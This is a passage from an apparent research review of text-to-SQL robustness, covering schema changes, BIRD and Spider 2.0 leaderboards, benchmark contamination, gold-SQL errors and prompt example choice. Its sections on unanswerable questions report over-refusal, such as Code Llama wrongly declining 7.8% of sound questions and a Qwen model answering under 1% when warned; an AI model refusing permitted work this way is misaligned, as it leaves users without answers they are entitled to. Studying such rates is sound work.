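An earlier study found a similar habit in models tuned on Spider. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Schema Generalizability of Text-to-SQL*, changed database structures and updated the gold SQL automatically. Some changes merged one table into another. Others replaced a table that linked two things with a foreign key, or did the reverse. A fourth kind turned a table's name into a stored value. For example, the answer to "How many singers are there?" might change from

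```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM singer;
```

to

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM people WHERE identity = 'singer';
```

The researchers tested RAT-SQL, a similar model called LGESQL, and T5 with and without PICARD. They scored exact match, which compares queries clause by clause. The average fell from 67% on Spider's development set to 35% on the changed set. (One table gives T5's changed score as 49.23%, but the drop printed beside it and a later table both imply 24.76%, the figure behind the 35%.)

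The real loss was larger than 32 points. For 34.3% of the questions, the program could not make a changed version, so Li and colleagues put the original in the changed set to keep it the same size. If those questions were of average difficulty, the models got only about 19% of the items that were actually changed right. However, some of the new gold SQL may be faulty, since only about 90% of the generated queries returned the same result as the originals, although the data were meant to be equivalent.

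When the changes affected only parts of the database that the query didn't use, the average fell to 60%. RAT-SQL and LGESQL lost two or three points, and the T5 models lost about ten, which the researchers attributed to awkward names their program had created. Losses were large when the correct SQL changed.

Li and colleagues suspected that the models based a query's structure on the wording of the question and used the schema mainly to fill in names. To check this, they trained a small model to predict only which SQL elements a query would contain, such as grouping, sorting or a nested query. On Spider's development set, it got all the elements right for 86.1% of the questions without the database and 87.3% with it. The schema made little difference because Spider's questions and databases follow familiar patterns.

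The models failed even on questions from their own training data. After the researchers changed the databases, RAT-SQL's accuracy on Spider's training questions fell from 98% to 61%, and T5's fell from 81% to 27%. Nearly every query failed when a table name had become a stored value. In a sample of 100 training questions, the thing the user asked for was never stored as a value in the database, so the models had no examples of this pattern to copy.

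As with *EvoSchema*, training on changed examples helped. Adding examples where the SQL changed along with the schema, equal to a fifth of the training set, raised RAT-SQL's score on the changed set from 44.7% to 67.2%. Adding examples where only the schema changed raised it to just 45.2%. Models apparently learn to check the schema's structure only when their training data pairs the same question with different queries.

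### The same data in ten schemas

Recent general models also give different answers when the database structure changes. *Same Data, Different Schemas* tests Gemini, GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models on two invented databases, one for a social-media service and one for a shop. The social-media database has ten alternative schemas, all containing the same accounts, videos and subscriptions.

The schemas differed in three kinds of design choice. Accounts could share one table with a column for their type, or streamers and subscribers could have separate tables. A list, such as a tag's alternative names, could be stored in a single cell or in a separate table. Links between entities could be stored as foreign keys or as tables. The models received 15 questions per database and the `CREATE TABLE` statements, but no stored values.

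The researchers had no gold SQL, so they ran the queries and checked how often the queries for two schemas returned the same answer to the same question. The scores are averages over all pairs of different schemas.

| Model family | Social media | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 81.6% | 88.7% |
| Claude | 67.8% | 82.2% |
| GPT | 43.6% | 69.3% |
| DeepSeek | 33.9% | 47.4% |

The social-media test used Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, among others. The shop test used clearer questions and some newer models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its higher scores don't show how much the models improved.

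If a model gives the same answer on nine of ten schemas and a different one on the tenth, pairwise agreement drops to 80%, because only 36 of the 45 pairs match. Gemini's 81.6% could therefore mean that about one schema in ten produced a different answer to a typical question. High agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a model can make the same mistake on every schema.

Some results differed because the question was ambiguous. When the researchers asked how many clips came from each live stream, Claude's query for one schema included streams with no clips, and its query for another left them out. A user might accept either answer. Other queries were wrong. One schema put live streams in the same table as other live content, and Claude didn't filter by type, which added about 2,000 records. On another schema, a query about creators went through the table of streamers and returned 1,480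 rows instead of 2,843, because many creators don't stream.

Schemas with a separate table for each kind of thing generally produced more agreement than schemas that combined several kinds in one table. Merged tables require a condition such as `type = 'streamer'`, similar to the `identity = 'singer'` condition that the 2023 models failed to handle. If the prompt doesn't include stored values, a model may also get the condition wrong by writing "clip" where the database has "Clip".

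In another test on the shop data, the researchers gave the models a description of the things in the database, their relationships, and how the schema represented them. Disagreement fell from an average of 28% to about 10% overall. Few working databases come with such a description, but the result suggests that the models often lacked information about the design rather than the ability to write the query.

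Kohita tested eight GPT, Gemini and Claude models from 2024 and 2025 on an artificial database with meaningless names. All eight answered every question correctly when the data were in one table, but only 21% to 26% of questions when the data were in three. Five of the models had identical scores, which suggests a shared habit. They used an ordinary join, which drops rows without a match, where the gold SQL kept those rows. Adding five examples to the prompt raised the three-table scores to between 59% and 94%.

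On real data about academic papers, the models did better when the tables were split. Without examples in the prompt, they scored 20% to 61% on a schema with much repeated information and 54% to 79% on the most finely split one. The difference was largest for counts and averages. When a table repeats a paper on several rows, a query has to count distinct papers, but the models often counted rows instead. Adding examples to the prompt raised scores by only two or three points on the split schemas, probably because five examples could not cover such varied questions.

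### When the schema no longer contains the answer

A restructured database still has the data, but sometimes a column needed to answer a question is gone. *ABISS* (2026), a benchmark in which text-to-SQL systems can interact with a user, counts a question as unanswerable if the schema lacks the tables, columns or links needed to answer it, such as a request for a department's administrative staff when no table contains staff data. The model should then decline to write a query. To do this well, it has to distinguish a deleted column from one that was renamed or moved to another table.

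In one *EvoSchema* test, the researchers removed columns that the gold SQL used, and in another they removed a table. They trained Code Llama to answer in these cases that the column or table information was insufficient. It gave the right response for 84.0% of the items with missing columns and 83.9% of those with missing tables. For another 5% of the items with missing columns, it declined to write SQL but wrongly gave a missing table as the reason. It therefore wrote SQL for about 11% of those items, slightly less than the 16% that the researchers mention.

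The same training made Code Llama wrongly decline 7.8% of the unchanged questions. If 50 of 1,000 user questions were unanswerable, the model would, at these rates, rightly decline about 42 of them and wrongly decline about 74 of the other 950, so most of its refusals would be mistakes. Wrong refusals were rare (about 0.4% or less) when the schema contained added or split tables, and much more common when it had fewer tables. The model may have learned to treat a short schema as a sign that something was missing, because the training items with a missing table were shorter than the originals.

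Newer models also struggle to decline at the right time. *PremiseSQL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, on 1,800 flawed questions and the 1,800 originals. In 200 of the flawed cases, the researchers removed a needed part of the schema. Others had vague wording, contradictory conditions or requests that SQL can't express.

When the prompt only asked for SQL, the models noticed 32% of the flaws on average. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, at 49%. A warning that the question might contain errors raised the average to 67%, but only to 59% where part of the schema was missing. The models noticed 92% of contradictions between the question and the schema. A missing column is harder to notice because another column often looks like a plausible substitute. Unlike most of the benchmark, the items with missing schema parts did not go through the usual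 human review, so some may still have had a valid answer.

A stronger warning caused many false refusals. When Lin and colleagues told the models that the question was definitely flawed, the models detected 93% of the flaws but wrote SQL for only 52% of the sound questions. The largest Qwen3.5 model wrote SQL for fewer than 1% of the sound questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did so for 94%. Gemini also did well with the milder warning, detecting 71% of the flaws and writing SQL for 99.5% of the sound questions.

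Developers can also separate the decision whether to answer from writing the query. *LatentRefusal* (2026) describes a check that uses the language model's internal signals to determine, before the model writes any SQL, whether it should answer.

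## Real-world databases, and test data a model may have seen

EvoSchema restructures databases but keeps the original questions. Moving a system to another dataset changes the schema, the stored values, the questions and the queries together, as happened with KaggleDBQA. BIRD and Spider 2.0 are much larger benchmarks of this kind. Both use databases from real applications, and models that had done well on Spider did far worse on them.

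### What BIRD and Spider 2.0 add to Spider

BIRD, which appeared in 2023, contains 12,751 pairs of questions and queries over 95 databases, according to the project's page, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*. The databases total 33.4 GB and cover more than 37 professional fields, such as hockey, healthcare and blockchain. The values keep their original, often untidy format, so a model may have to convert a value before comparing or sorting it.

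BIRD also provides hints, called external knowledge. For example, one query about loans needs the condition `account.type = 'OWNER'`, which a model can't work out from the question alone. The hint is that only account owners qualify for loans. A separate score measures how fast the queries run.

XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0*, from the group behind the original Spider, describes 632 tasks based on business databases, many with more than 1,000 columns. Some of these databases are on cloud services such as BigQuery and Snowflake, which have their own dialects of SQL. A solution may take several queries and more than 100 lines. Of the project's three current versions, the most relevant here is Spider 2.0-Snow, which has 547 text-to-SQL questions, all on Snowflake, along with documentation for the databases.

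These are the scores of three models around the time each benchmark appeared:

| Model | Spider | BIRD without hints | BIRD with hints | Spider 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 67.0 | 25.4 | 34.4 | – |
| ChatGPT | 70.1 | 24.1 | 37.2 | – |
| GPT-4o | 86.6 | – | – | 10.1 |

The Codex and ChatGPT scores are for the development sets. Their Spider scores come from Rajkumar and colleagues and from Liu and colleagues, who used their own prompts, so only the size of the drop is informative. Hints raised Codex's score by 9 points and ChatGPT's by 13.

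The *Spider 2.0* abstract reports a similar contrast. An agent, a program in which a language model can run queries and react to the results, solved 21.3% of the tasks using OpenAI's o1-preview. The abstract compares this with 91.2% on Spider and 73.0% on BIRD, but does not make clear whether the same agent achieved those scores. The project page gives 17.1% for o1-preview.

Systems designed for the older benchmarks failed almost completely on Spider 2.0-Snow. CodeS 15B dropped from 60.4% on BIRD's test set to zero. CHESS dropped from 66.7% on BIRD to 1.3%, although the two entries may not use the same underlying model. Some of this loss probably comes from the Snowflake dialect and from schemas too long for these systems to process, rather than from misunderstanding the questions.

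### The best scores in 2025 and 2026

Data engineers and database students who had the hints scored 92.96% on BIRD's test set. The best automatic score was 71.8% in July 2024, and *Agentar-Scale-SQL* (2025) had reached 81.67% by September 2025. The top of the leaderboard was still at about 82% in August 2026, according to *Putting Task Expertise into RL Achieves State-of-the-Art Performance on Text-to-SQL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026).

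The Agentar score comes from a system that makes many calls to language models. It writes a varied set of candidate queries, revises them, and picks one through a tournament. BIRD's separate track for single trained models restricts complex preprocessing, retrieval and agents. Google Cloud reported 76.13% on that track in November 2025.

In June 2026, Google reported a score of 80.04% for Gemini-SQL2, which it built on its general model Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google's own comparison put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about 72.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 70.9%, according to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*. Google claimed first place, but Agentar had already reported a higher score, so the claim may refer only to single models.

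Zhu and colleagues report the first result above the human reference. They trained ReViSQL-K2.6 on questions and queries that experts had checked. For each question, the model writes 16 queries, a program groups them by the result they return, and the system picks one from the largest group. This costs $0.56 per question. The general models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra scored in the mid-80s at seven or eight times the cost.

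These figures are not directly comparable with the human score of 92.96%, which is for BIRD's original test set. The researchers used a corrected version of Mini-Dev, a set of about 500 questions from BIRD's development set. Most of the researchers also helped make the corrections, and the article appeared on the website of Thinking Machines Lab, whose training service they used.

Spider 2.0's page gives no human score. On 31 May 2026, the highest score on Spider 2.0-Snow was 90.31%, by a system called Native mini, followed by 86.28% for a system from AT&T and RelationalAI. Scores depend heavily on the program built around the model. The next table compares Spider-Agent, the basic agent that XLANG Lab recommends for testing models, with other systems that use the same models.

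| Model | With Spider-Agent | With other systems |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 25.8 | 38.4 (Chat2DB-Agent), 61.4 (WindAgent) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.6 | 54.8 (AutoLink), 63.8 (DSR-SQL) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.8 | 38.0 (ReFoRCE) |
| o1-preview | 23.6 | 31.3 (ReFoRCE) |

On the Spider 2.0 leaderboard, Spider-Agent scored 10.6% with DeepSeek-R1, while the best system using the same model scored 63.8%. Either figure could be mistaken for the model's own score. A model's low score on Spider 2.0 may therefore reflect how developers connected it to the database more than whether it can write the SQL.

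### Why a lower score does not measure robustness

Suppose a developer tunes a model on dataset A, where it scores 80%, and then tests it on dataset B, where it scores 50%. The 30-point drop might mean that the model copes badly with unfamiliar data. B might also just have harder questions. To separate the two, the developer could tune a second copy of the model on B and test both copies on both datasets. The results might be:

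| | Tested on A | Tested on B |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned on A | 80% | 50% |
| Tuned on B | 65% | 60% |

Even the copy trained on B gets 60% on B, 20 points less than the first copy gets on A. Those 20 points reflect B's greater difficulty (or the quality of its training data), and only the remaining 10 points of the first copy's drop come from moving to an unfamiliar dataset.

Spider and BIRD can be roughly compared in this way. RESDSQL, tuned on Spider, scored 84% on Spider's development set. In EvoSchema, Code Llama scored 58% on unchanged BIRD questions after training on BIRD's own training set, even though its input contained only the tables each question needed. The 26-point gap partly reflects differences between the two models, but it suggests that much of the drop from Spider to BIRD would remain for a model trained on BIRD.

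A matched comparison would also have to give the model the same kind of information, the same number of attempts and the same tools on both datasets. On BIRD, ChatGPT scored 13 points lower without the hints, even though the databases were the same.

Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit* that programs for scoring execution accuracy also differ in how they treat extra columns, row order and empty results. Most accept only one gold query per question, which favours models tuned to the dataset's conventions over prompted ones such as Codex.

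The crossed test is not possible for prompted models, because outsiders rarely know whether the models saw either dataset in training. Testing such a model on familiar and unfamiliar data requires a previously unpublished dataset that is as difficult as the old one.

### Termite, a new dataset made to resemble Spider

Ranaldi, Ruzzetti and colleagues (2024) built such a dataset, Termite, in *Investigating the Impact of Data Contamination of Large Language Models*. It has 202 questions on ten databases that they wrote by hand. The databases average 4.0 tables, compared with 4.2 in Spider's development set, and have about the same number of columns per table and a similar share of abbreviated names. The questions are plain and need no outside knowledge, as in Spider. To keep Termite out of training data, they distribute it encrypted, together with the key, so a person can open it but a web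 crawler is unlikely to.

They also checked whether people find the two datasets equally hard. Ten annotators who knew SQL saw a question and a diagram of the database, and tried to pick the correct query from three options. On average, they got 91% right on Spider and 94% on Termite. This is a fairly weak check, because recognizing a correct query is easier than writing one. With scores this high, a difference in difficulty could also go unnoticed.

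The first experiment tested whether GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, had memorized Spider's schemas. Ranaldi and colleagues took the SQL statements that create each database, removed the sample rows, hid a quarter of the column names in every table, and had GPT-3.5 fill in the gaps. For the student table, it might be given `id`, `full_name`, a gap and `country`, and would have to supply `sex`. A model could infer some names from the rest of the table, so the researchers compared GPT-3.5's scores on the two datasets.

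GPT-3.5 restored 33.4% of the hidden names in Spider and 13.2% in Termite. It restored every name in two of the 20 Spider databases, but no more than 44% in any Termite database. Scores varied so much between databases that, by a rough calculation, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in twenty. Spider's names might also be more conventional and so easier to guess, though more of them are compounds (63%, compared with 51% in Termite), which should make an exact match harder.

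The second experiment measured how well GPT-3.5 wrote SQL. This time the model received the complete schema with sample rows. The researchers then made the task harder by removing the foreign keys and sample rows, on the theory that a model that has memorized a database can do without them. The figures are test-suite accuracy, averaged over databases.

| Difficulty of the query | Spider, full schema | Termite, full schema | Spider, links and rows removed | Termite, links and rows removed |
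|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90.1 | 74.0 | 91.1 | 62.0 |
| Medium | 77.2 | 67.1 | 72.7 | 63.7 |
| Hard | 48.8 | 28.3 | 48.7 | 22.7 |
| Extra hard | 30.9 | 31.1 | 29.0 | 29.0 |

With the full schema, GPT-3.5 scored 10 to 20 points lower on Termite than on Spider at three of the four difficulty levels. Ranaldi and colleagues conclude that prior exposure to Spider inflates the model's score on it. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out other differences between the datasets as the cause, and there was no gap at the hardest level.

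The results of removing the foreign keys and rows are weaker evidence than the researchers claim. The biggest loss, 12 points, was on Termite's easy questions. Easy queries use only one table and don't need foreign keys, so the loss must come from the missing rows or from chance, since 12 points is about six questions. On medium questions, GPT-3.5 lost slightly more on Spider than on Termite. Only the hard questions fit the theory well, with a loss of nearly six points on Termite and none on Spider.

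It is also unclear how remembering column names would help, since GPT-3.5 was given them when it wrote the SQL. Having seen the questions with their gold SQL would help much more, but the test with hidden names doesn't measure that. Rajkumar and colleagues looked for such exposure in Codex and found no sign of it, while the rewording test in *SPENCE* suggested that newer models may have seen the questions. Ranaldi and colleagues say small pilot tests pointed to exposure in GPT-4 as well.

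A hidden test set reduces the risk but may not remove it. BIRD's test set is private, but Ranaldi and colleagues warn that a benchmark built from public sources such as Kaggle or Wikipedia can use databases a model has already seen, even if the questions are new. For one version of its later benchmark, BIRD-CRITIC, the BIRD team emailed out the solutions to keep them away from automated crawlers.

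In December 2024, XLANG Lab released all the Spider 2.0 questions with their correct results, so that developers could test their own systems, along with a small part of the gold SQL. Two weeks later, it advised against tuning models on that SQL. Models trained since then could have seen the correct results, which is one more reason for caution about scores near 90%. However, there is no direct evidence that exposure raised those scores.

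### Errors in the gold SQL

A model can also lose points because the gold SQL is wrong. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) found faults in 52.8% of the 498 distinct questions in BIRD's Mini-Dev and 62.8% of the 121 questions in Spider 2.0-Snow whose gold SQL is public.

The researchers started with an agent based on OpenAI's o3 model, which ran queries on the database to test each item and wrote a report. Two of them independently checked every item the agent had flagged, and all four discussed the cases where those two disagreed. They then looked for similar mistakes in other questions about the same databases, and for Mini-Dev they added faults that an earlier audit by the company Arcwise had found. The agent was right about 83% of the BIRD items it flagged. Since the researchers did not check every unflagged item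 as closely, they may have missed some faults.

An item can have more than one kind of fault:

| Fault | BIRD Mini-Dev (263 faulty items) | Spider 2.0-Snow (76 faulty items) |
|---|---|---|
| The query misinterprets the data or schema | 152 | 44 |
| The query doesn't match the logic of the question | 77 | 37 |
| The question is ambiguous | 78 | 18 |
| The domain knowledge is wrong | 28 | 9 |

The most common fault is a kind of mistake that models also make on unfamiliar databases. One BIRD database stores Formula 1 lap times as text, and a question asks who had the slowest third lap at the French Grand Prix. The gold query sorts the times in descending order, but text is compared character by character, so a lap of "11:00" ranks as faster than one of "2:05". No lap in the original data was long enough to reveal the error, so Jin and colleagues added an eleven-minute lap when they corrected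 the item.

In another BIRD database, one table lists both schools and school districts, and several gold queries about schools fail to exclude the districts. A Spider 2.0 query for weather near a given point passes latitude before longitude to a Snowflake function that expects longitude first.

The 52.8% includes debatable cases as well as plain errors. Nearly a third of the faulty BIRD items have an ambiguous question, sometimes in addition to another fault. Some of the other judgments are strict. For example, the researchers mark a query wrong if it calculates a patient's age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year, because the result is a year too high before the patient's birthday. Many users would accept that. The Arcwise audit of the same questions gave a lower estimate, but still found faults in 32.3% of them.

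### How corrections change the rankings

To see whether these faults matter, Jin and colleagues took a random sample of 100 questions from BIRD's development set and corrected the 48 that had problems. They then ran all 16 systems on the leaderboard whose code was public and worked on their machines, first on the original questions and then on the corrected ones. Twelve systems improved and four got worse. These are some of the changes in rank:

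| System | Rank on original questions | Rank on corrected questions |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | 4 | 13 |
| GenaSQL | 6 | 1 (tied) |
| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 |

CHESS's score rose from 62% to 81%. It gained a point on 12 questions where the researchers corrected only the gold SQL, and on 11 of the 12 its first answer had matched the corrected query. In five of the 12, the original gold query had counted duplicates.

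CodeS 15B, by contrast, fell from 56% to 52%. On two questions, it lost the point because it had made the same mistake as the annotator. A tuned model can learn such mistakes from its training data. Zhu and colleagues checked about 2,500 items from BIRD's training set and found the gold SQL wrong in 52.1% of them. Part of a tuned model's lead on BIRD may therefore come from reproducing BIRD's errors, and that part would disappear on any other dataset. The evidence for this is thin, however, because there are only two such questions and some of the systems that fell in the ranking had not been tuned in this way.

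The researchers compared rankings using a correlation coefficient, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The ranking on the 100 original questions correlated strongly with the ranking on the full development set (0.85), so the sample was reasonably representative, but only weakly with the ranking on the corrected questions (0.32). The new order is uncertain too, because with 100 questions and 16 systems, a few answers can move a system several places. The researchers also revised each item until they and the o3-based agent agreed, which might favour systems that reason like o3. The safest conclusion is that a lead of a few points on BIRD doesn't show which system is better.

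Systems can reach 82% on BIRD despite its many faulty items because the annotators' faulty queries often return the right result on the data at hand, as with the lap times, and because systems sometimes make the same mistakes. If the hidden test set is about as faulty as Mini-Dev, the people who scored 92.96% on it must have agreed with many of the faulty answers. Their score is then a doubtful upper limit for a system that answers the questions correctly.

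BIRD's team had already corrected the development set in September 2023. ChatGPT's score then rose from 37.2% to 42.2% and GPT-4's from 46.4% to 49.2%, with no change to either model. Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*, found the problem in older datasets as well. More than two-thirds of a strong system's apparent failures on Spider, BIRD and KaggleDBQA came from flawed labels.

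Labelling errors affect comparisons between datasets. If a system scores 90% on one dataset and 70% on another, and two-thirds of the failures on each are labelling errors, the share of questions it actually gets wrong rises from about 3% to 10%, ignoring wrong queries that pass. The real drop would then be about seven points rather than 20. Labelling errors distort the results of a test like Dr.Spider or EvoSchema less, provided the same faulty items appear before and after the change, because many of the errors then lower both scores.

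### When the data or the answers change

Even a correct gold answer can go out of date. Suppose a benchmark stores 2 as the answer to "How many female students come from France?", and then another French woman enrols. The correct query now returns 3, and the scoring program marks it wrong. A query that misses her, perhaps because it reads an old copy of the table, still passes.

Some answers change even when the data stay the same. A query that calculates a patient's age from the current date returns a different number next year. BIRD largely avoids this because its scoring program runs the gold SQL and the predicted query on the same database, so both results change together. Spider 2.0 asks developers to submit their query results as files, which it compares with stored answers. That only works if the data don't change and no question depends on today's date.

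The benchmark's makers can also change the answers. XLANG Lab keeps a log of changed examples and warns that leaderboard scores will change with them. It also repaired the scoring program and updated the affected scores. Jin and colleagues audited the Spider 2.0 queries as they stood on 20 August 2025. XLANG Lab updated the gold queries on 29 October, so the 62.8% error rate may no longer apply. Scores from before and after that date may also differ for reasons unrelated to the systems.

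Developers comparing two systems on Spider 2.0 need to test both with the same version of the data and answers. Rerunning the gold SQL for each test would be safer, but for most of the 547 Snow questions only the stored answers are public.

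## Reworded questions, and which prompt examples made Codex more robust

Moving from Spider to BIRD changes the databases, questions and queries together. Zhuo and colleagues changed only the wording of the questions and kept the schema, the stored data and the correct SQL the same. They then tested whether examples in the prompt made Codex (code-davinci-002) less sensitive to the rewording. They used GeoQuery and Scholar, the two single-database datasets from the study by Rajkumar and colleagues.

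Developers can make a small fine-tuned model more robust by training it on altered questions. Zhuo and colleagues consider this impractical for a model as large as Codex because it takes too much computing power and too many labelled questions. Changing the examples in a prompt requires far less of both.

### Seven ways to alter a question

The study covers seven kinds of alteration, illustrated here with a question about states that border Iowa:

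| Alteration | Illustration |
|---|---|
| None | which states border iowa |
| Add typos | which sttaes border iowa |
| Delete words | states border iowa |
| Swap words | states which border iowa |
| Replace words with others that fit the context | which states adjoin iowa |
| Insert words that fit the context | which neighboring states border iowa |
| Paraphrase the whole question | what are the states next to iowa |
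| Add an irrelevant phrase | which states border iowa who is who |

Some of these changes can destroy the meaning. Removing "border", for example, leaves the question without a definite meaning. The researchers therefore generated several candidates, used a language model to pick those most similar to the original, and had people choose among them. The human step matters because such a model can rate "the highest mountain" and "the lowest mountain" as very similar.

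Without examples in the prompt, typos did little damage on GeoQuery, but full paraphrases did a lot:

| GeoQuery questions | Accuracy | Correct answers out of 182 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.1% | 104 |
| With typos | 53.9% | 98 |
| Fully paraphrased | 31.9% | 58 |

The percentages match whole numbers of correct answers on a test set of 182 questions. At that size, a score near 57% has a margin of error of about seven points either way. Comparing the two versions of the test is more precise because they use the same questions, but the net loss of six correct answers to typos could still be partly due to chance. The net loss of 46 to paraphrases is too large to be explained by chance. Even if all 58 correct answers to paraphrased questions were among the original 104, robust accuracy would be only 56%.

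Codex lost much less on Dr.Spider's reworded questions, 14.5 points on average. Many of Dr.Spider's sets change only one kind of word, while a full paraphrase can change most of the question. Some paraphrases may also have changed the question's meaning despite the checks. Nearly half of the workers' rewordings for Dr.Spider changed the meaning.

On Scholar, Codex answered only 12.2% of the original questions correctly without examples, too few for robust accuracy to mean much.

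### More examples, and robust accuracy figures that conflict

The researchers then added randomly chosen pairs of questions and SQL from the same dataset. These are the results for GeoQuery:

| Examples in the prompt | Standard accuracy | Perturbed accuracy | Gap | Reported robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.5% | about 53.5% | 13 points | 75.7% |
| 50 | 84.6% | 66.6% | 18 points | 83.2% |

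Codex answered 104 of the 182 original questions correctly with no examples, 121 with five and 154 with 50. The examples may have supplied conventions that the schema doesn't contain, such as the population above which a city counts as "major".

It may seem contradictory that robust accuracy rose while the gap between standard and perturbed accuracy widened. In principle, both can happen. Take a test of 100 questions:

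| | Right before the change | Still right after it | Newly right after it | Total right after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few examples | 50 | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| Many examples | 90 | 75 | 1 | 76 |

Robust accuracy rises from 80% (40/50) to 83% (75/90), while the gap grows from 5 points to 14. With many examples, the model starts with more correct answers that a change could make wrong and fewer wrong answers that it could make correct.

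This can't explain the published figures. If Codex answered 84.6% of the original questions correctly, and still answered 83.2% of those correctly after they were altered, it must have answered at least 70.4% of the altered questions correctly (0.846 × 0.832), but the paper reports 66.6%. Robust accuracy can't be higher than perturbed accuracy divided by standard accuracy, which is 78.7% here. Averaging over the seven alterations doesn't resolve the conflict, because they all use the same original questions.

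Another table in the paper, comparing ways of choosing examples, gives the robust accuracy for 50 random examples as 73.22% instead of 83.22%. The lower figure is possible, and the difference of exactly ten points looks like a typing error. If 73.22% is correct, robust accuracy fell slightly between five and 50 examples instead of rising by more than seven points. But a single wrong digit wouldn't fully explain why the reported robust accuracy is impossibly high from ten examples onwards. The researchers may have calculated it differently from their stated definition, or combined results from different runs.

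Perturbed accuracy is therefore the better measure. It rose by about 13 percentage points when the prompt had 50 examples instead of five, which is about 24 more correct answers out of 182 for a typical alteration. The added examples clearly helped Codex answer altered questions, but it is unclear whether they also made its correct answers less likely to become wrong when a question was altered.

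More examples don't always help when the test questions differ from them. *On Distributional Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Classification* (2025) tested models on sorting texts into categories, with examples that differed from the test texts in subject, in dialect or through deliberate alterations. Accuracy fell as the number of examples grew. The GeoQuery result may have been different because its examples came from the same database as the test questions, so they contained useful information about tables and conventions even when their wording didn't match. Examples for text classification may contain less information of that kind.

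### Altered examples helped less than ordinary ones

Zhuo and colleagues tried to reduce errors on altered questions by including some as examples in the prompt. These helped less than adding the same number of ordinary examples.

A likely reason is that an altered example repeats SQL the prompt already contains. Suppose the prompt includes "which states border iowa" with its query. Adding "which sttaes border iowa" shows the model that a misspelling can leave the answer unchanged, but Codex could apparently handle misspellings already, since typos hurt it so little. Adding "how long is the ohio river" instead introduces another table, column and form of question.

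Fine-tuning doesn't involve quite the same trade-off, because a training set can hold thousands of altered items alongside the originals. EvoSchema offers some indirect support, although it changes databases rather than the wording of questions. In its tests, too, putting a few altered examples in GPT-4's prompt helped much less than training Code Llama on altered items.

### Six alternatives to random choice

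Only a limited number of examples fit in a prompt, so the researchers compared random choice with six other ways of choosing them. Each of the six selects one set from the example pool for the whole test, without using the test questions. None requires the examples' gold SQL, so a developer with a list of past questions could choose 50 first and write queries only for those.

The confidence method has Codex write a query for every question in the pool, then selects the questions whose queries Codex gave the lowest probability. This provides answers where Codex is least confident. But Codex may have low confidence on many similar questions for the same reason, and the selected examples would then repeat each other.

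**Clustering.** Three of the methods divide the pool into as many groups as there are places in the prompt, then take the most central question from each group. For 50 examples, a common procedure starts with 50 provisional centres and assigns every question to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the middle of its group and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. This avoids filling the prompt with near-duplicates, because similar questions end up in the same group and only one of them is chosen. The three methods differ in how they measure the distance between questions:

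- Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one question into the other. "Which states border Iowa" and "which states border Ohio" are close. A short question and a long one are far apart even if they mean the same thing.
- TF-IDF represents each question by its words and gives rare words more weight.
- Sentence embeddings place questions with similar meanings close together, even when they share few words.

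The TF-IDF weight of a word in a question is the number of times it occurs there, multiplied by the logarithm of the pool's size divided by the number of questions that contain the word. In an invented pool of 500 questions, the weights for words that occur once in a question might be:

| Word | Questions containing it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| state | 250 | ln(500/250) = 0.69 |
| border | 50 | ln(500/50) = 2.30 |
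| density | 10 | ln(500/10) = 3.91 |

Two questions about population density are therefore closer than two questions that share only the word "state". The weighting has a drawback for a dataset like GeoQuery, because the names of states and rivers may also be rare. Unless someone removes the names first, a question about Iowa's rivers and one about Iowa's neighbours may end up in the same group because both contain "Iowa".

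**Perplexity.** A language model assigns a probability to each word of each question in the pool, given the words before it. A question's perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of these probabilities. If the model gives every word a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. One method selects the questions with the lowest perplexity, which tend to have ordinary wording, and another selects those with the highest, which tend to be unusual. As with confidence, either method can choose many questions of the same kind.

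### How large is the lead of TF-IDF clustering?

Clustering on TF-IDF did best on both datasets, with a robust accuracy of 85.1% on GeoQuery and 62.6% on Scholar. Its lead over random choice on GeoQuery depends on which baseline is right:

| 50 examples, GeoQuery | Robust accuracy | Perturbed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF clustering | 85.1% | about 77.8% |
| Random, in the table on the number of examples | 83.22% | 66.58% |
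| Random, in the table on ways of choosing them | 73.22% | 66.58% |
| Lead of TF-IDF clustering | 1.9 or 11.9 points | 11.2 points |

A later revision of the paper describes the random baseline in the second table as a separate run. A separate run could explain why the robust accuracies differ, but then the perturbed accuracies would probably differ too, and they are identical to two decimal places.

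If the standard and perturbed accuracies for random examples are right, the limit calculated above means that their robust accuracy was at most 78.7%, so TF-IDF clustering led by at least 6.4 points. This rules out the 1.9-point lead, though it doesn't prove that 73.22% is correct. The 6.4-point figure also assumes that TF-IDF clustering's 85.1% is right, and the same column of the paper's earlier table contains impossible values.

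The 11.2-point lead in perturbed accuracy doesn't depend on the disputed figures. It amounts to about 20 more correct answers out of 182 for a typical alteration. The lead exceeds the margin of error on the difference between two methods, however much the seven versions of a question tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, the test would have only 182 independent items, and the margin would be about nine points. If the versions were fully independent, it would be between three and four points.

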